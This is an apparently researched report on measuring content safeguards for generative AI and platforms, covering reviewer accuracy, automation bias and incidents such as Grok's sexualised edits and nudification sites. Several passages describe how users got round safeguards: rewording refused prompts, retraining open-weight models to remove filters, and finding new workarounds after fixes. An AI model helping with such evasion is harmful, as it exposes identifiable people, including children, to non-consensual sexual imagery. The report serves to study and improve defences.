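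Some developers publish counts, such as Runway's 516 reports to NCMEC in 2025, mentioned in the first section. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, how many bans users appeal and how many appeals succeed. Its appeal figures have the same weakness as those from platforms, perhaps to a greater degree. Someone banned for a first offence may open another account instead of appealing, and a company that explains its bans poorly gives users little to argue against.

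A count of blocked requests would be hard to interpret without the total number of requests and an audit of the blocked ones. More blocks could mean more misuse, a stricter threshold, more customers or one person trying repeatedly. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% of live traffic, from its tests of Constitutional Classifiers, is more informative because it at least accounts for total traffic.

The number of reports to NCMEC is similarly hard to interpret. ROOST points out that a small group of companies sends the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. As better tools spread, the number of reports could rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same. Meta's services sent over 2 million reports in the third quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth, but we can't tell from those totals alone whether abuse or detection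 increased. A generative AI provider that sends no reports may have very effective safeguards or may not be checking for abuse.

### Which lessons apply to generated content

Developers of generative systems can use platforms' sampling methods with little change. A developer can have people judge a random sample of blocked outputs to estimate precision, and a much larger random sample of delivered outputs to estimate how many violations got through. The second sample matters more for a generator than for a platform, because other users may see and report a post that a platform missed, but often the only person who sees a private image generator's output is the one who requested it. Sampling private conversations intrudes on users who have done nothing wrong, and a company has to weigh that against knowing its miss rate.

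Appeals are a weaker measure of error for generative AI filters than for platform moderation. Someone whose post is removed may have lost a photograph, an audience or some income, and has a particular item to defend, whereas someone whose prompt is blocked has lost a few seconds and will probably reword it. Few wrongful blocks will lead to a complaint, so a low number of appeals is not evidence that over-refusal is rare. Rephrased prompts may be a better indicator. If many people slightly rephrase a blocked request and the result is harmless, the filter was probably too strict. But people trying to get around a safeguard also rephrase, so someone has to review a sample of the results.

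A generator can stop an item before it exists, which no platform can do with an upload. For a platform, speed is part of the error rate, because thousands of people may see a post before the platform correctly removes it. A generator's output classifier can block an item before anyone sees it. Prevalence measured by views is a poor measure for a generator, because a picture that one person saw in private may reach millions if that person posts it elsewhere.

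Blocking a prompt before the model generates an image makes false positives harder to measure, because there is no image to judge. To find out how often an input filter blocks harmless images, a developer has to run a sample of blocked prompts in a closed test and check the results. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 came close to this by recording what each filter would have done to images that another layer would have stopped. For some content, such as sexual images of children, a company can't responsibly generate the images just to measure its filter.

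Platforms can also limit the distribution of doubtful content instead of removing it. In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the distribution of about 285,000 violent or graphic items in the EU and removed about 26,000. A generator that shows its output only to the user can't reduce distribution, but it can return a safer picture, as OpenAI's thinking mode does.

The largest difference between platforms and generators is how easily people can try again. A platform user who wants to get a prohibited video past a filter has to alter the file and risk losing the account each time, while a generator's user can change a few words and get a new picture in seconds. Suppose 100 people each want a prohibited image, the safeguards stop 90% of attempts independently, and everyone tries until they succeed or have made ten attempts. They will make about 651 requests, and the safeguards will block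 about 586. The company can report that it stopped 90% of violating requests, but about 65 of the 100 people got the image they wanted. A developer's records would be more useful if they counted people as well as requests, including how many accounts obtained a prohibited output after an earlier block.

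## Studies of human reviewers: accuracy, cost and harm

Meta's audits, like most of the tests in earlier sections, use human verdicts as the correct answers. Many systems also use people as the last safeguard, to decide what to do about flagged content. Both uses depend on how accurate reviewers are and how much they can review.

### From a flag to a decision

Large platforms let software decide the clearest cases. According to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company could remove a post automatically when a violation was nearly certain, and it ranked less certain cases for human review. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* adds that software sends each case to reviewers who know the language and subject. Meta ranks cases by how harmful the post could be, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

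The ranking matters most when reviewers get more flags than they can handle. If a company gets 100,000 flags a day and can review 90,000, the backlog grows by 10,000 a day and reviewers may never reach the items at the bottom. A privately generated image isn't spreading yet, so a company ranking a generator's queue has to rely more on severity and likelihood.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when software flags a ChatGPT conversation for possible violence. A trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case for closer investigation. If a violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them opening new ones. It contacts the police when conversations suggest an imminent and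 credible risk to others. Users can appeal the decision to OpenAI.

The process for CSAM is stricter. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 explains that when the company's classifiers flag an upload as possible CSAM, it removes the upload until a moderator has judged it. If the moderator finds the upload illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC. Software also counts each account's violations, sends warnings and can close accounts after repeated misuse, but a person has typically judged the violations that lead to closure.

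### Review before or after release

Review before release can prevent anyone from seeing a prohibited image, but it delays every item it covers. Even a 30-second check would be a long wait for someone used to getting a picture almost at once, and the item may also have to wait in a queue first. Review after release causes no delay, but by the time a reviewer blocks sharing or closes the account, the user has already seen the image and may have saved it.

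A company can compromise by holding only flagged items for human review, as OpenAI does with suspected CSAM. Most users won't notice, but, as in a classifier cascade, the reviewers never see violations that the first stage missed.

### How often reviewers agree

Researchers often measure agreement between two reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck. If the reviewers give the same verdict on a share *pₒ* of items, and would do so on a share *pₑ* by chance, then:

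κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

For the Bluesky study described earlier, two of the researchers judged each post and a third settled disagreements. Majumdar and colleagues report a κ of 0.813, which they call substantial agreement. In practice, its meaning depends on how common violations are. If two reviewers each flag a share *b* of items, the chance that the second confirms a flag by the first is:

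*b* + κ(1 − *b*)

When agreement between two reviewers has a κ of 0.813 and half the items break the rules, the second reviewer confirms 91% of the first one's flags. If only 2.7% of items break the rules, the share the researchers found among random Bluesky posts, the second reviewer confirms 82%, even though the two agree on 99% of all posts. An audit of rare violations could therefore label almost a fifth of removals as mistakes only because two careful people read the rules differently.

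Commercial reviewers have less time to be careful. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) cites research in which moderators often had to decide within about 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times a shift. Their errors are also systematic. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes field research in which vague policies and time pressure led moderators to be stricter with people who write in a direct, informal way.

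Having two people judge every case would double the labour. *Venire* (2024) describes a less labour-intensive system for volunteer-run communities, where one person usually decides each case and disagreements go unnoticed. A model trained on past decisions predicts which cases moderators would disagree about, and the system sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, though not necessarily more accurately.

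### People and models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was brand safety, which means identifying content that some advertisers don't want to appear beside. The videos covered drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Reviewers watched at most the first minute of each.

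The table gives results for the reviewers and four of the models. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, so they are approximate.

| Reviewer | Risky videos missed | Safe videos wrongly flagged | Cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3% | 2% | $0.65 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2% | 23% | $0.04 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 5% | 17% | $0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 7% | $0.28 |
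| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 9% | $0.02 |

The best models had an F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.98 for people, but that gap understates how much models and people differed on safe videos. Gemini-2.0-Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than people did but wrongly flagged about ten times as many safe ones. The test design may have contributed, because the researchers asked each model several yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and counted one "yes" as a flag, so each question added another chance of a false positive.

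People were also more consistent across subjects. Their recall was between 96% and 98% in all three areas, while GPT-4o's was 92% for drugs, alcohol and tobacco but only 64% for death, injury and conflict. The models generally did worse on videos that weren't in English. All six misclassified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. The study doesn't give human error rates by language.

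These results suggest having a model screen videos first and people check only those it flags. If 1% of videos were risky and Gemini-2.0-Flash did the screening, people would check about 23% of the videos, and the average cost would fall from $0.65 to about $0.19. If people's misses were unrelated to the model's, the two together would miss about 5% of risky videos, slightly more than people alone.

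All six models are now well out of date, and the newer figures favour AI. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests its newer systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that by November Meta was saying its systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Meta gave only relative figures. If its reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, 13% fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7%.

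### Why human labels are an imperfect standard

Any such comparison needs someone to decide which answers are right. The study by Levi and colleagues started with the reviewers' own verdicts, and a senior colleague checked a sample of them. If a reviewer's mistake went unchecked, it was treated as the correct answer, and a model that had judged the video correctly was marked wrong. The checks caught some mistakes. For example, one reviewer had passed a video featuring a fictional serial killer, which all six models had correctly flagged as death and injury.

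If 3% of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels scores higher. This is a realistic worry at Meta because its moderation models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting. A fairer test would have several people judge each item independently and settle disagreements without knowing which verdict came from a model.

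### How many reviewers would a generator need?

When OpenAI released Images 2.5, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*. Assume that software flags 1% of them for review and that each review takes 30 seconds. OpenAI has published neither number. The work would then take:

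3 billion × 1% × 30 seconds = 900 million seconds = 250,000 hours a week

Reviewing 1% of 3 billion images a week, at 30 seconds each, would take 6,250 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for breaks, training, second opinions or appeals. At 10 seconds per image, it would take about 2,080 people. At the more recent figure of 4 billion images a week, reviewing 1% at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300. Reviewing all 3 billion images at 30 seconds each would take 625,000.

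The reviewers in the brand-safety study cost $0.65 per video of up to a minute. At half that price per image, 30 million reviews a week would cost about $10 million. This is only a rough estimate because wages vary so much between countries.

Human review needs far fewer people when the policy is narrow. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, or about 4,900 a week, according to its *Trust & transparency*. Even if reviewers checked ten flagged items for every report and spent 30 seconds on each, the checks would take about 400 hours a week, the work of about ten full-time people. Investigating accounts and writing reports would require more staff, but the total would still be far below 6,250 people.

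For broader policies, a company has to choose which cases deserve a person's time. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake. If a model is wrong with probability *eₘ* and a reviewer with probability *eₕ*, a review is worth its cost when:

cost of review < (*eₘ* − *eₕ*) × cost of a mistake

The paper reports tests in which a review cost between 40% and 90% as much as a mistake. That range might suit mildly rude comments, few of which would be worth reviewing. Wrongly closing an account or missing an image of child abuse does far more harm, so even a small reduction in the chance of error can justify a review.

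### Harm to reviewers

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 24% reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% reached a score associated with clinical depression. Over a third said they had encountered child sexual abuse material at work.

Earlier surveys had found higher rates, with 35% reporting moderate to severe distress and 48% reaching the depression score. Those surveys were open to anyone online, so moderators harmed by the job may have been more likely to answer. The new survey's 80% response rate makes its figures more reliable for this company. Its moderators were younger, more often male and mostly based in Asia, so the lower rates don't show that conditions in the industry have improved.

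Moderators who saw upsetting content more often were more distressed. Those exposed daily scored about 4.7 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those exposed less than monthly, and they had more symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from witnessing other people's suffering. These results are consistent with exposure causing harm, but the survey was done only once and asked about content that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of it distressing. The survey also had no comparison group, and half of the 89 people who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

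People who used their employer's wellbeing services had fewer trauma symptoms than those who didn't, but their general distress and wellbeing were not significantly different. Those who worried about confidentiality did worse on all three measures, so a service that staff don't trust may help only people who need it less, or nobody.

Reducing reviewers' exposure to disturbing material is a strong argument for automation, and Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work it wants AI to do. But if software handles the mild cases and leaves the worst ones to people, fewer people will do the job and each may see more disturbing material.

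Generative AI also adds the related job of testing models before release. Testers repeatedly try to make a model produce harmful content, then record what they see. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares them with moderators and points out that testers also have to think up the abuse themselves.

### Replacing contract reviewers with AI

Platforms are cutting review staff quickly. Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated tools. The remainder, under 3%, could still be more than 5 million videos.

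*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that job cuts by TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain have affected hundreds more people. The platforms have also moved some of the work elsewhere, so software isn't replacing every lost job.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder reports that language models have taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle, and that Meta plans to exceed 90% for some kinds of content. The *Financial Times* put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to lower error rates.

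Some employees disagree with Meta's account. According to Dupré, they told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, that some teams have only half to two-thirds of their former staff, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Their accounts include no error rates, and people may judge a system more harshly when it threatens their colleagues' jobs. But Meta's averages and the employees' accounts could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall and more in a particular language.

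### What people still do

Even companies that are automating quickly still have people make some decisions. Meta says it uses people for appeals against closed accounts and reports to the police. Both have serious consequences and are few enough for people to handle.

People can also look for abuse that no classifier has learned to recognise. OpenAI's human investigators search its services for new patterns, such as ways of using its tools for fraud. Meta, by contrast, thinks AI is better suited to areas like drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics. The two approaches are compatible if people identify a new tactic and software then looks for it at scale. But a company that dismisses most of its reviewers may have fewer chances to notice the first examples.

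Understanding context is a weaker reason to use human reviewers than it used to be. OpenAI relies on reviewers to judge intent from a whole conversation because automated signals may miss it. But software can also combine signals that a person would overlook. Meta gives the example of an account takeover in which a login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each looked harmless on its own. Reviewers have the clearest advantage when they can get facts that the software lacks, such as a user's explanation on appeal.

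Classifiers also need people to supply and check their labels. Meta trained its models on past decisions, including reviewers' rulings on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. OpenAI has human raters check its automated systems periodically. A company that stops collecting new human decisions can no longer tell whether its models still apply the policy as people would. Checking this takes a steady sample of careful judgements, which requires far fewer people than reviewing every flag.

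### Do reviewers correct software or defer to it?

A reviewer who sees a classifier's verdict may accept it without checking. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 permitted images, and reviewers who judge images independently would clear 95 of them. If they instead accept the verdict on 30% of the images and judge the rest independently, they will clear only about 67, and the company will be paying for human review that repeats about a third of the classifier's mistakes.

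Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. One of the largest experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), had 2,784 participants check AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a better opinion of AI also corrected fewer. Moderation software could easily create the same problem by letting a reviewer confirm a flag with one click but requiring a written reason to reject it.

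Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested experts on realistic tasks, and other studies of this kind found much less bias than the rest. Many of the remaining studies used online workers who had little stake in the task and a reason to hurry. Commercial moderators are experienced but have only seconds to decide, so they could resemble either group.

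Experiments closer to moderation also give mixed results. Li and colleagues had 50 people judge disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Without help, participants tended to favour the more powerful side in several situations. Suggestions labelled as coming from AI reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The suggestions were actually based on human moderators' judgements, and the researchers had checked that they were good. The experiment therefore shows that good advice can help people, but it did not test whether they would notice bad advice.

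*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested how people reporting illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA) respond to bad AI advice. One version of the assistant, called evaluative AI, helped people choose the right legal provision when its suggestion was wrong. But when it recommended removing too much content, it didn't reliably stop people from requesting excessive removal. A better interface can therefore make people less likely to follow one kind of bad advice while they still follow another, and in this case the remaining deference would increase over-refusal.

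A company can measure deference by having some reviewers judge a sample of flagged items without seeing the classifier's verdict, then comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who do see it. It can do the same with appeals, where the reviewer usually knows that someone has already ruled against the user. Deference would make platforms' reversal rates too low as a measure of error, but ordinary disagreement could make them too high, since a second reviewer will sometimes overturn a correct decision. The number of original mistakes could therefore be higher or lower than the 50 million reversals under the DSA.

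## Incident reports: which layer failed and how people adapted

Most of the error rates cited so far come from systems whose safeguards were running. But several well-known failures involved a safeguard that was missing, switched off, or present on only one route to the model.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

Users of Elon Musk's social network X can send requests in public posts to Grok, a chatbot from his company xAI. On 29 December 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to make women and children appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them.

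The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that rate gives about 3 million sexualised images, or 190 a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate *New York Times* estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

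The CCDH's figure of 23,000 images of children is less precise. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The figure is a central estimate of sexualised images that probably show children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, incorrectly describes it as a minimum count of CSAM. The 65% is not a miss rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok refused.

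Vergnolle writes that simple text prompts were enough to get these edits. An input filter should easily catch a plainly worded request to undress someone, and an output classifier should recognise most of the resulting pictures. Either X had no such checks on this feature or it had set them to allow these edits, and outsiders can't tell which. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed the safeguards or never built them. She also cites accusations, not findings, that xAI trained the model on CSAM and left out "industry-standard guardrails".

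Human review could not have filled the gap. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Three people spending 30 seconds on each image could together check 14,400 in a 40-hour week, which is the number of sexualised images Grok made in about 76 minutes.

X first responded by restricting the feature to paying users on 9 January. This reduced the number of people who could make such images and tied each one to a payment, but it didn't check any request or picture. On 14 January, X added technical limits on edits that undress people.

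Engadget reported that the standalone Grok app was still undressing people in photographs after the second restriction. X had apparently added its fix to one product rather than to the model, where it would have covered every route to Grok. There were several routes, since Vergnolle counts three variants of Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform. This is evidence of poor removal, but it doesn't establish that Grok was still generating such images, since some could have been old.

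Regulators have been slower. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*, the European Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026. Vergnolle was still awaiting its outcome on 3 December. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, also has an inquiry, which it opened after the reports about Grok. Its October update on X mainly concerned hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

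Vergnolle studied the three annual risk reports that X had to file under the Digital Services Act and found that none of them assessed Grok. In one report, X called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on the platform as low risk because it judged its controls adequate. Grok's omission matters for the choice of layer because a company that leaves a generator out of its risk assessment has no reason to measure the generator's filters.

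### The EU ban on nudification tools

The scandal added to pressure for a specific ban. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July to add one, which began to apply on 2 December. It covers systems that generate CSAM and systems that, without the person's explicit consent, generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity.

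A provider may not offer such a system in either of two situations:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that takes no "significant technical modification" to obtain, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

The second situation covers general image generators and chatbots. The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards at every layer, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, checks on prompts, classifiers, limits on use and ways to report abuse, but it doesn't require any one of them. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Theorists recommend stating a maximum miss rate for policies that depend on meaning, but the ban doesn't set one, so a company will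 have to argue that its own rate is low enough.

The ban exempts realistic pictures of partly undressed adults that show no intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, so it probably would not have covered many of Grok's edits that put women in bikinis without their consent. No one has published an estimate of how many of the 3 million images were of that kind.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how their app stores, search engine and social networks keep people from finding these tools.

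The same morning, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline. The sites had drawn 38 million visits in October, 6.3 million of them from the EU. One day is too short a time to judge whether the ban will work.

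The sites' main safeguard was a box or pop-up where users confirmed they had consent. This is an input filter that accepts whatever the user claims. The sites also asked the user instead of the person in the picture, whose consent the law requires.

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested ten sites with a photorealistic image of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected the image because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. Using an invented person protected real people but weakened the test, because the ban protects identifiable people and a site that undresses an invented person could in principle still block a real one. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process uploads or allow tests with photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

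### Open models and filters that users can remove

The image checker described earlier was separate from Stable Diffusion's weights, so anyone running the model on their own computer could switch it off. Later versions had more of the protection in the model itself, because the developer had filtered explicit images out of the training data. But anyone could change the weights, and users got around the protection by retraining the models. Laboratory tests of models with concepts erased also suggest that safeguards built into a model can fail when users can change its weights.

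Fine-tuning is now important enough in making abuse imagery that the *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) gives it a separate section in its chapter on how people generate the material. The report is from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it.

European law divides responsibility between the developer and the person who alters the model. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that someone who deliberately removes an open model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result, which is treated as a new system. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making developers liable for every misuse would stifle open research and leave the market to a few large companies.

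The ban doesn't settle whether switching off a filter bundled with a model counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, a developer can comply by including a filter that any determined user will remove. Otherwise, the developer needs a safeguard that is harder to remove, and the evidence on erasure suggests that nobody has a reliable one for common visual content. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

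Many people use open-weight models through somebody else's website, where the operator can add a filter. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, also runs demonstrations of them called Spaces, and AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined the ones that edit images. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, seven of the nine most popular of these undressed a woman in an AI-generated photograph after one plain request, while ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse such requests. Only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of checking outputs. Hugging Face's policy already forbade non-consensual intimate images, but enforcement was missing.

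AI Forensics also set up its own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. These data are unusually useful because they include requests whether or not they would have succeeded. AI Forensics found that 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those (about 61% of all requests) aimed to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. The share targeting a minor is 6.7% in the report but up to 4.5% in a later technical note. The two figures may use different denominators.

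False alarms are much less of an obstacle at this base rate. The filter in the first section's example had a precision of 9%, but here its precision would be above 99%. A host could hardly justify having no filter by arguing that most flags would be wrong.

The base rate on an unfiltered service is probably high partly because other services refuse these requests, while someone who wants to change the background of a holiday photograph can use almost any editor. In the AI Forensics report, Bouchaud and Semenzin add that they relied partly on a language model's judgements, left out private Spaces and could not rule out later changes to Hugging Face's moderation.

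A filter for non-consensual intimate images needs more than a nudity detector. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) tests for such images partly by checking whether the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable in the result. This requires a layer that compares the input with the output, which ordinary input filters and output classifiers don't do. Even this comparison can't establish whether the person consented.

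### ChatGPT images after a repair

A hosted service with several working layers fails differently. In June 2026 the BBC reported on images that testers had obtained from ChatGPT. OpenAI added protections, but the testers said they then found other ways around them. According to Köver, researchers reported in October 2026 that people could also evade the safeguards on newer image models from OpenAI and Google.

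Such results are about what one would expect from OpenAI's own figures. In its test of Images 2.5, roughly 1% of hostile prompts led to an unsafe image, so testers who keep trying will probably get one, especially if they learn from each refusal. Even if they find a new workaround, the fix may have stopped people who copied the first one and would never have looked for another. To find out whether the fix helped, a developer could compare how many attempts the same testers needed before and after it, with the same time limit.

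It is also hard to tell from these incidents which layer let the images through, because users see only the resulting picture. The input filter, the model's training and the output classifier must all have failed to stop it, but only the developer's logs show whether one of them detected a problem and scored it below its threshold.

### A hijab and a dress

In October 2026 the *Guardian* tested how chatbots edited photographs of women. They removed a hijab but refused to remove a dress.

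The refusal suggests that the chatbots could recognise a request to take off someone's clothing. They most likely agreed to remove the hijab because their policies define exposure by body parts and don't list hair. If so, every layer worked as designed, and a stricter threshold or a second classifier trained on the same rules would have made no difference because the edit didn't break them. But a realistic picture of a woman without the hijab she wears can seriously violate her privacy.

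A careful reviewer can separate the two kinds of failure by applying the written policy to the request. If the reviewer would block the edit, the detector failed. If not, the company has to change the policy first. Outsiders can do this check only if the company publishes rules detailed enough to apply.

The policy is also hard to fix. A ban on removing any head covering would block edits to hats and cycle helmets. A narrower rule on religious dress would still stop a woman from editing her own photograph, unless the company could confirm who she was. European law won't require either rule, because its list of intimate parts doesn't include hair.

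### Which failures become public

Grok's images became a scandal partly because anyone on X could see them. A private generator could produce as many images without leaving a public record. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues point out in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026) that current EU rules depend on victims finding and reporting the images, and many victims presumably never find out.

Counts of victims can also include people for whom no manipulated image was found. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or "associated with" deepfake pornography. They found manipulated images still online for eight of the 50, all women. Others appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography, or only in leftover search results. Those pages can be harmful, but they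 don't show that anyone generated an image.

Blocked attempts rarely become news, so we can't use incidents to rank services by safety. Suppose one service receives a million prohibited requests and blocks 99.9% of them, while another receives 2,000 and blocks half. Each produces 1,000 prohibited images and could get the same headlines. A journalist who tries ten prompts would almost certainly get a prohibited image from the second service, but would have about a 1% chance with the first. Such small tests can therefore find services with hardly any safeguards, but they are a poor way to compare services with strong ones.

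Developers' threat reports on misuse have a similar bias. A company can describe only the users it caught, so the reports leave out those who returned unnoticed under a new account.

### Where people go after a ban

Some users adapt to safeguards in public. Civitai, a model-sharing site, banned models of real people's likenesses after pressure from payment processors. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When journalists sent Hugging Face a list of models for making sexual images of real people, it removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

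Models like these also weaken the case for erasing celebrities from an open-weight model. Even if a developer removes a famous person completely, someone else can train a small add-on on public photographs and share it. Other users then don't need the photographs or the skill to train an add-on themselves.

Commercial services can move as well. Shultz and colleagues find that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strictest platform rules apply only to the largest companies. At least two of the nudification sites in Mantzarlis's investigation sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A site using an open-weight model can operate without an account that a developer could monitor for misuse.

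The sites still depend on other businesses. Mantzarlis found that they used Cloudflare and Google services, and that Meta carried advertisements for the platform behind one of them. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require app stores, payment companies, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve. The Civitai case suggests that payment companies can change a large site's policy, but it also shows how quickly the material can reappear elsewhere.

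None of this shows how much abuse a ban prevents. The 5,000 models moved, but some of their users may not have followed. Measuring the effect would require usage counts from many services before and after a ban, and the services with the weakest safeguards have little reason to share them.

### How fast a company can repair each layer

After a failure, the time needed for a repair depends heavily on where the company makes it.

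| Where the change goes | Fastest useful change | What slows a better one |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the feature | Switch it off or limit who can use it | Deciding how to restore permitted uses |
| Input filter | Block a term or edit a written policy | Covering other wordings without blocking harmless prompts |
| Output classifier | Change the threshold or edit a written policy | Collecting labelled examples and retraining |
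| Human review | Give reviewers a new instruction | Hiring, training and clearing the backlog |
| Hosted model | Make a small edit to the weights | Retraining, then testing the other layers again |
| Open-weight model | Publish a corrected version | Copies that people have already downloaded |

Computing time is rarely the main cause of delay. Some of the erasure methods described earlier edit a model in seconds, and switching off a feature requires no training. Yet X took 11 days to limit Grok's editing feature to paying users and 16 to add technical restrictions. At 190 sexualised images a minute, each day of delay added about 270,000 images. Most likely, either nobody was responsible for stopping the feature or the company didn't want to stop it.

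The fastest changes are also the least selective. Turning off all edits of people would have stopped the abuse of Grok immediately, but it would also have blocked harmless edits, such as those to family photographs. A company can do that for a few days while it builds something more selective. Nobody has published how many permitted edits X's restrictions blocked, so the extent of over-refusal is unknown.

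A quick repair to a filter also covers only the products that use that filter, as happened with the standalone Grok app. Changing the model takes longer but reaches every product that runs the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can't make either change to existing copies, and can only act against the sites that host them or the people who misuse them. Legal action is slower than any technical repair. The EU's ban began to apply almost eleven months after X's second restriction, and most of the largest nudification sites were still running.
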